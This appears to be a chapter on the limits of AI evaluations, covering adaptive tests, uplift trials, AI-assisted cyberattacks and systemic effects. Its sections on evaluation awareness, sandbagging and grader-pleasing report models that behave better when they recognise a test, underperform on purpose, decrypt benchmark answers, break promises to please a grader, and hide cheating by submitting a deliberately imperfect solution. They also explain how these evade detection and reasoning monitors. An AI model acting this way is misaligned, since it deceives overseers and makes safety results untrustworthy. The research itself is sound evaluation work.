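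Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 exhausted runs without cutting them off. Some agents improved greatly. Opus 5's score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance, and passed its item-by-item score. Overall, though, 47 of the 60 runs, down from 48, still fell clearly short of what the same model achieved item by item. Most of the shortfall therefore came from poor choices of method. In 31 of the original runs, the agent did worse than a fixed script that used the same number of tokens to label a sample and train a small model on it. Every agent used the same harness, and a harness that checked whether the answers covered the whole file would have caught the 49-line mistake.

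### Tests that adapt to the model

Evaluators can make the test responsive too, by choosing each task in the light of the model's earlier answers. Some computerised exams for people work this way, using item response theory. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the test-taker's ability and picks a question of matching difficulty. The information that a question provides about ability is

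I = a<sup>2</sup> P(1 − P),

where P is again the chance of a correct answer and a the question's sharpness. With a equal to 1, a question that the model has an even chance of answering provides 0.25 units, and one that it would get right 95 per cent of the time provides 0.05. One well-matched question is thus worth about five easy ones. The evaluator needs fewer questions and reveals fewer of them, which slows contamination.

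Two models no longer answer the same questions, which makes their scores harder to compare. The scores are comparable only if each question is equally hard for any two models of the same ability, and this can easily be false if the models have had unequal practice. The method also assumes that ability stays constant during the test, so it can't account for a model that learns as it goes.

An evaluator looking for weaknesses adapts the test differently, following up each failure with similar tasks. This finds weak spots quickly but distorts the average score. Suppose a model always fails on one topic, which makes up a tenth of the questions, and always succeeds on the rest. It scores 90 per cent on average when the questions are chosen at random. If the evaluator follows each failure on a randomly chosen question with four more questions on the same topic, every ten randomly chosen questions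 lead on average to nine successes and five failures, and the score falls to 64 per cent. Counting only the randomly chosen questions returns the score to 90 per cent.

Adaptive testing does not reveal how a model performs on untested tasks, as Wu and colleagues' hidden block of failures showed. In *LLM Capability Limits*, Liu (2026) calculates how large the error can be, even with adaptive tests, for a model that makes yes-or-no decisions. The calculation does not assume that similar cases get similar answers. If the 100 most common cases make up 80 per cent of the workload, an evaluator with 100 perfectly accurate tests can still misjudge the model's chance of saying yes by an average of 10 percentage points in the worst case, which is half the untested share.

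Evaluators also change tests between models. In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts at Earthborne Rangers by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI, which then banned the card. Earlier models had used it without discovering its full potential. Epoch AI reran three of them under the new rule and left the older scores in place, after checking that the ban made no significant difference to several strong models. The new version better tests the tactics Epoch AI wants to measure. But the best human player had relied on the same card, and finding an unforeseen way to win is part of what people mean by improvising.

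## Models that behave differently when they recognise a test

A model can behave differently in a test than in real use, even when evaluators give every model the same test. Its score then accurately describes its behaviour in the test but is a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. Three properties of a model can cause this, and they bias scores in different ways.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model has this ability if tests look different from ordinary requests and it has learned the difference. The ability does not by itself change the model's score, just as a driver who notices an examiner in the passenger seat may drive as she always does.

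Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which lowers a model's capability score. To sandbag, a model needs the ability being tested, a reason to hide it (an instruction is enough), and enough control to give wrong answers where it could give right ones.

A grader-pleasing model does what it predicts the marker (a program, another model or a person) will reward, even when users or developers want something else. Capability tests normally reward right answers, so such a model has little reason to underperform deliberately. Its capability score is inflated only where it can exploit flaws in the marking. In a test of conduct, however, it may look better behaved than it is.

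### Why tests of conduct suffer more

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its specific capabilities. The two kinds of test differ in what a model can fake. On a capability test, a model can hide an ability it has but can't easily fake one it lacks, just as someone who speaks no French can't fool a French examiner for long. A genuine success therefore still supports a lower bound on what the model can do, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may be holding back on purpose, and repeating the test doesn't help because the model could hold back 3,000 times in a row.

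Recognising a test can also raise a model's capability score if it leads the model to the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 was being tested on finding obscure information on the web, recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Evaluators have to discard such successes, as they would any other cheating.

Good conduct is easier to fake, because refusing a harmful request takes no special skill. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r in real use and at a rate t in tests it recognises, and it recognises a share w of the test cases. If it treats the remaining cases like real use, the test will find a rate of

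w·t + (1 − w)·r.

If r is 10 per cent, t is 0 and w is 90 per cent, the test finds misbehaviour in 1 per cent of cases, a tenth of the true rate. But t can also be higher than r. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful prompts when real-world consequences seem absent. If t is 20 per cent and r and w stay the same, the test finds misbehaviour in 19 per cent of cases, and the model looks worse than it is. Evaluators therefore can't treat a conduct score as a lower or upper bound on misbehaviour in use unless they also know how often the model recognises the test and how its behaviour then changes.

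### How researchers measure recognition

One way to measure whether a model can recognise a test is to show it transcripts and ask whether each came from a test or real use. Researchers summarise the answers as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each of the three large companies scored higher than its predecessors.

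The models' answers depend heavily on the question. GPT-5.4 almost never classed transcripts of some programming and office tasks as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind the tasks, but it nearly always did when they asked where the same transcripts had come from. The choice of real-use transcripts matters too, because every model judged those written by Claude models more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

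Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on awareness, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so without being asked. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that asking afterwards doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the test while it was answering.

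Smaller open models are worse at recognising tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them on chat transcripts. Only 24 beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Some of these models were probably recognising the format of benchmark questions. When the researchers used prompts that separated format from purpose, one version of Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, barely above chance.

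Researchers can also look for signs of recognition inside a model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the model's internal activity on each prompt and averaged the difference between the two prompts across all pairs. The result was a probe, a direction along which they could place the activity from any new prompt. In all six open models they studied, the probe separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

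The same models almost never mentioned a test. On an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the probe's reading and the model's words stayed below 0.19. However, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such probes respond overwhelmingly to the standard layouts of benchmark questions. Heidari and colleagues took their tests and conversations from different datasets, so layout rather than awareness could explain part of their result.

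Some models mention tests when they write out their reasoning, but how often they do so varies widely. Li and colleagues cite mentions in up to a third of runs when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested for scheming, and a rise from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) examined 15 models on prompts containing hints about someone's preferences, and 11 of them mentioned a test less than 5 per cent of the time in every condition.

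Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, combine several of these methods. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the findings. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no information about which way those choices went or how large the effect was. Readers therefore can't tell whether to adjust the model's safety results up or down.

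### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Evaluators can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by adding a line about testing to the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) placed two Claude models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. However, *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, also found that a note about testing greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested.

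A line like this tells the model that it is in a test and also hints at what the evaluators want to see. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, examined these two effects separately, using OpenAI's tests of agents that run into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective shifted the results substantially, and giving it an incorrect objective shifted them substantially in the opposite direction.

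Hsu and Arnesen also compared the tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use. The comparison depends on the real decisions being as difficult as the test ones, which is hard to ensure.

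Another experiment suggests that the purpose a model attributes to a test matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined how Qwen3-32B reasoned about potentially harmful requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it took it as a test of its boundaries. Counting mentions of testing would combine these two interpretations, even though they predict very different behaviour.

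Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests in several framings. The models complied with 18.0 per cent of the original requests on average. This fell to 13.2 per cent when the prompt included a note that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2 per cent when it included a note that the situation was real. Recognition of a test can't explain why both notes had nearly the same effect. Perhaps each suggested that the answer mattered. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a significant change, though some changes were large. One mid-size model's compliance rate rose by 30 percentage points when the request was framed as hypothetical.

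The same cue can push two models in opposite directions. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that when the instructions said safety researchers would review the response, Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmful requests about 34 points less often, while Qwen3-235B refused 22 points more often. The average shift is a drop of 6 points, but an evaluator who added 6 points to both refusal rates to correct for the cue would be wrong by about 28 points for each model.

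Other studies found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1 per cent. This gap is the difference between how readily a model complies when it thinks its developers are observing it and when it doesn't. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions testing far more than earlier models did, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

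Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly, which avoids putting hints in the prompt. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes one such experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned testing much less and misbehaved more, as would be expected if recognising tests had improved its behaviour. However, Anthropic chose these features because they had become stronger during alignment training, so suppressing them may also have undone some of that training.

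### What a mention of testing is worth

A model may remark that a scenario looks like a test and still behave no differently. Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, quoted by cheema, says that Claude may flag a suspected test but should act as if the consequences may be real. On this view, frequent mentions of testing are harmless and may just show that a model reports its suspicions openly.

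Whether a model mentions being tested is also unreliable evidence about what caused its behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compared how often models acknowledged hints from users and hints from tools, and the difference remained when transcripts that mentioned testing were excluded. In the experiment with Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B, the prompt's wording predicted changes in refusal better than anything in the models' reasoning. Neither model had mentioned the evaluation in the cases that produced the 34- and 22-point shifts.

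A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognised the test and changed its behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. The gap between tests and real use was still 7.0 percentage points in their main model and 65.3 points in a smaller one. The experiment shows that a model can act on recognising a test without mentioning it, but because the researchers trained the behaviour in, it doesn't show how often ordinary models do so.

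Some evaluators distrust a whole test if the model often mentions that it is being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results from three extreme scenarios, which involved blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Claude Haiku 4.5 had often recognised them as tests. Because the suite consisted of variants of these scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised them when it did not say so. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess another leading model's alignment for a similar reason.

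### Deliberate underperformance

Researchers can easily get a model to sandbag by telling it to. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites work showing that leading models can do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while maintaining their general performance. The same work showed that the people who control a model can shape its scores through training as well as instructions, so a low score may reflect a choice by the developer.

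Neuropsychologists have long had a similar problem with patients who may be exaggerating memory loss. On a forced-choice test, someone who doesn't know the answers should score at about chance. A much lower score suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. Blind guessing on 100 four-option questions gives 10 or fewer correct answers only about once in 7,000 tests.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models that researchers had told to underperform. The models were expected to avoid the correct answers, but they favoured certain answer positions instead, so a normal-looking score did not rule out sandbagging. The *Option-Order* study found that these position preferences might reveal sandbagging, but warned that a more sophisticated model might not show them. It also reported that an earlier study had defeated detection methods based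 on accuracy alone. Adding random noise to a model has sometimes recovered hidden abilities, but this requires access to the model's parameters.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that the best-known demonstrations of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, are weak evidence of what models do of their own accord. In one, the instructions required wrong answers to dangerous questions. In another, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to. Nobody had told it to fail, so the result shows that it could work out a reason to sandbag from its goal, but the researchers had supplied both the goal and the threat to it.

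Published cases of unprompted sandbagging are rare. Anthropic found none when it monitored Claude Opus 5 in use inside the company, though monitors could mistake a deliberate failure for an honest one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts a related case from the Claude Mythos system card, in which a model hid that it had cheated rather than hiding an ability. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect one would have looked suspicious.

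### Siding with the grader

A model that tries to satisfy its grader and one that tries to serve its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers put these claims in training documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

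They then measured R, the rate at which each copy used a given style, and calculated

Δ = logit R(grader prefers it) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite),

where logit R is the logarithm of the odds, R / (1 − R). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. To validate the method, they applied it to models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right one, though it sometimes failed for a model trained to please users.

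The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Their preferences among the other three parties changed comparatively little.

The researchers then compared an early and a late version of the model in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise after learning from the documents what the grader rewards. In each case, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

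| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. When the late version expected a reward for honesty, it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time. An evaluator who tested only that condition would have thought it more honest than the early version under either belief. The change in belief also had a larger effect on the late version in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report.

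These versions of o3 are not the one OpenAI released, and safety training might have changed the result. In the coding experiments, the trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether later versions had learned the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found that none accounted for the change.

The two o3 versions reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts from tests designed to detect this behaviour, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Monitoring only their reasoning would probably have missed some of these actions. Correcting the behaviour is also difficult, because if developers train a model against each failure they find, it may become more honest or just learn more about what graders reward, and its score on the next honesty test could improve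 either way.

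## Effects that arise from users, organisations and scale

When evaluators test a model alone, they write the task out for it and mark its answers. In use, a person decides what to ask and which answers to trust, and an employer decides what happens to the work. Anyone with enough money can also run the model thousands of times. The results can therefore be much better or worse than you would expect from the score, even if the model behaves exactly as it did in the test.

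Researchers measure an AI model's effect on users with uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model. If 30 per cent of people complete a task with the model and 20 per cent without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. The calculation doesn't include the model's benchmark score. A model that scores 95 per cent brings no uplift if people can't get the answers out of it or could have done the task anyway. Someone may still benefit from a model that fails the task alone if they can do the parts it can't.

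### Patients and chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine they had fallen ill. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants then chose a level of care on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use any method they would use at home, usually a web search. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

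| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people with chatbots, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when they were given the full scenario, partly because users left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the necessary details, and in 9 of those the user never added more. Users also had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. The users' final lists were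 39 per cent correct, only slightly better than if they had copied down every suggestion. The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A medical benchmark would not have predicted this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80 per cent while users succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. An exam question describes a case that a doctor has already put in order, whereas in a real consultation somebody first has to turn the patient's story into such a case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap". Simulated patients were not a good substitute for real users either.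 When a second model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, and its results on a given scenario bore no relation to how real people did on it.

The researchers collected these figures between August and October 2024, published them in February 2026, and regard them as a lower bound on what newer models could do. A model that asks better questions could recover much of the first loss. People also get used to chatbots, and the comparison group changes, since an ordinary web search may now return an AI-written summary.

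### Novices in a biology laboratory

The largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory had a less clear result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but no instructions for the tasks. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to have internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

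Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five without them (6.6 per cent). This is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The team had planned for rates of 40 and 19 per cent. With so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

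Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with access to the AI models did better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without) and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a statistical model fitted afterwards to all five tasks, access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

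The participants may also have got less out of the models than skilled users would. Two in five never uploaded an image, although much of the work involves judging how something looks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences on one task, so gaps in their knowledge caused some of the shortfall.

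Novices gained far more on computer-based biology tasks, where access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). On some of the benchmarks, novices with a model beat the models working alone, the reverse of what happened with the patients. Together, the two biology studies show that novices can gain a lot from a model on written questions even when no comparable gain is detected in laboratory work. They do not prove that manual work caused the difference, because the studies used different tasks and participants.

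Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. A repeat of the trial today would involve much stronger models and participants with another year's practice in using them. It is hard to run trials quickly enough to keep up with new models. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection ran a small trial comparing how much Beam and the Chinese model Kimi K3 helped novices produce a written plan. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the results were not statistically significant and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection's laboratory trials, for more capable models, were still at an early stage.

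### Software developers

Experts can also misjudge what they gain. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 pieces of work they needed to do on large software projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The researchers measured the change in working time as

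S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

after adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. S came out at +19 per cent, so a task that would have taken two hours took about two hours and 23 minutes. The developers had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time. After the trial, they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21 to 56 per cent faster, but on artificial tasks. One of those tasks was to write a very basic web server, which requires no knowledge of an existing project and probably resembles many examples in the models' training data. METR's developers knew their code intimately, so they had less to gain from AI. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date.

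METR (2026) tried to update the result with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By February 2026, it estimated that AI cut working time by 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

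Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 3 of the 20 hours, or 15 per cent. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of zero. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concludes that the true saving was likely larger than its estimates, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much larger.

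Asking people is easier, but the first trial gives good reason to distrust their answers. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in that trial had been.

In November, two METR researchers tried a study design that lets everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone does the same task, participants cannot withhold tasks that suit AI. But the pilot covers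 a single task, and comparing two models gives no estimate of how much either helps compared with no AI.

### When faster work does not mean more output

A developer who writes code faster may not help her company produce more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026 using records of their programmers' work. Companies adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at recent adopters with changes at companies that had not yet adopted the tools. The method assumes that, without AI, both groups would have changed in similar ways.

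After companies adopted coding agents, their programmers added 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more changes for review. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. The extra code piled up in review, where colleagues check each change before it goes into use. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for revisions.

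Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and has time to review 100. With agents it writes 123, but it can still review only 100, so its output stays the same. If each review also takes 10 per cent longer, the team can review only 91, and its output falls even though every programmer is more productive.

Such a bottleneck may be temporary. Companies can move people from writing to reviewing, or hand part of the reviewing to AI. The gain would then show up in their output without any change in the model. Chen and Stratton's figures are averages over whole companies, including staff who hardly used the tools, and cover only how companies first adjusted to agents.

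### What a low success rate costs

People can also get useful results from an unreliable model by running it again and again. Suppose a model succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts, each attempt costs $10, and a program can tell at once whether an attempt worked. Let N be the average number of attempts needed for a success. The first attempt always takes place, and 95 per cent of the time the user is back at the beginning, so

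N = 1 + 0.95N,

which gives N = 1/0.05 = 20. A success therefore costs 20 × $10 = $200 on average. In general, if each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p. If a specialist charges $2,000 for the same job, the model that fails 95 per cent of the time is ten times cheaper.

The $200 is an average, and an unlucky user will pay more. After 20 attempts, a user still has a 36 per cent chance of having had no success (0.95<sup>20</sup>). To be 90 per cent sure of at least one success, a user has to budget for 45 attempts, or $450.

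The cost of checking matters as much as the success rate. If an attempt costs $10 to run and a person spends half an hour checking the result at $60 an hour, each attempt costs $40. At a 5% success rate, each success costs $800. Unreliable checking is a worse problem. If the checker accepts every correct result but also one failure in ten, 100 attempts will yield on average 5 good results and 9.5 bad ones, so about two-thirds of what the user keeps will be wrong. Repeated attempts are therefore most valuable when results can be checked automatically and reliably, as with a formal proof or a guessed password.

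The calculation also assumes that each attempt has a fresh 5 per cent chance. A model might instead succeed every time on 5 per cent of targets and never on the others. Retrying would then not help someone who wants to break into one particular hospital's network. A criminal who would accept any hospital could try a thousand and expect to get into 50, still at $200 each. The model's usefulness therefore depends on whether the attacker needs a specific target, although the benchmark score is 5 per cent either way.

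### Attacks that are cheaper but not new

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. The attackers combined software built for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's findings that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run, so they could find in minutes a forgotten access key that might previously have gone unnoticed for years.

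A benchmark of the hardest attacks a model can carry out would have given little warning of this, because these attacks were easy. The change was in c, the cost of an attempt. Defenders can respond by lowering p, the attacker's success rate. If an organisation fixes enough weaknesses to cut p from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the average cost of a success rises from $200 to $1,000. The NCSC thinks standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also noisy and so easy to detect, although future versions may be stealthier.

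Defenders also use AI. In Martin (2026), *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, describes large technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and the Linux kernel project fixing more than a thousand in a month. Each fix protects only those who install it, so the same models may make organisations safer if they install updates and less safe if they don't.

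The NCSC's evidence comes from incidents that organisations reported, with no comparison group, so nobody can tell from it how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. It is also going out of date quickly. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the rise in attacks, and by December it had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

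### Agents that respond to one another

As more people use agents, the agents deal with each other more often, and the outcome can differ from anything a test of one agent would reveal. Suppose two shops sell competing products and each lets an AI agent set its prices each day. Each agent can see past prices and its own results, and its instructions are to earn a good long-run profit. Nobody tells the agents to cooperate, and they cannot communicate.

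An evaluator could test whether an agent alone in a market finds the most profitable price, but that test would not show whether two such agents would undercut each other or both keep their prices high at customers' expense.

Competent agents might keep prices high without any agreement, because undercutting a rival can reduce their own profit over time. Say two shops each earn $100 a day when both keep prices high and $40 when both keep them low. If one undercuts the other, it earns $160 on the first day, but then the rival cuts its price too. Over ten days, the first shop earns $160 + 9 × $40 = $520 by undercutting, compared with $1,000 if both keep prices high. An agent that plans better for long-run profit is more likely to see this, so a higher score on a test of business skill could go with a worse result for customers.

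These figures are invented, and real sellers also face new competitors and regulators, so the example is not a forecast of what pricing agents would charge. But a regulator who wants to know whether pricing agents will compete has to test them together.

### Testing the model, its users and society

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes evaluating AI at three levels. The capability level covers the model and its technical parts. The human interaction level covers how the model affects its users and whether it works for them. The systemic impact level covers effects on the economy, public institutions and the natural environment. For misinformation, evaluators would measure how often a model produces false statements, whether readers believe them, and whether trust in shared sources of news declines. A model that often makes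 errors may mislead few people if the application labels its output clearly, and the damage to public debate also depends on whether a country has institutions that check facts.

The proposal borrows from safety engineering. In complex systems, accidents can arise from the way sound parts interact, so engineers no longer judge a system safe just because each part passes inspection. The code-review bottleneck is a problem of this kind, and pricing agents that kept prices high would be another. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations available in October 2023 and found that most tested capability and few covered the other two levels.

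The main objection is that evaluations at the wider levels are slow, expensive and hard to interpret. The participants in the biology trial spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and the results appeared six months after the last session, by which time developers had released stronger models. A benchmark can produce a score for a new model within days. Effects on society are hard to isolate because there is often no comparable society without the model. Weidinger and colleagues concede that systemic effects are noisy and that some may become known only after release. They suggest using forecasts and experience with similar technologies until then.

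Attribution is difficult even inside one company with full records. METR had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it.

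These are good reasons to run fewer of the wider studies and to choose them carefully, but a capability score still does not answer the wider question. The studies also produce findings that may remain useful after their headline numbers are out of date. The medical trial's success rates describe the models of 2024, but its transcripts show that evaluators should check whether any later chatbot asks for the symptoms that people leave out, and whether people can tell which of its suggestions to act on. Those checks need far fewer than 1,298 people. METR's fixed task takes only eight hours per participant, so evaluators could repeat it for each new model, as long as they replace the task before the models learn it.

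## How evaluators argue that a model cannot do something

An AI company may have only weeks to decide whether to release a new model, far less time than a laboratory trial takes. Several companies have published safety policies that tie this decision to thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a model needs stronger protections. One example is the ability to help novices make a known biological weapon. To release a model without those protections, a company has to claim that the model is below the threshold. This claim puts an upper bound on what the model can do, and failed tests support it only when combined with further assumptions.

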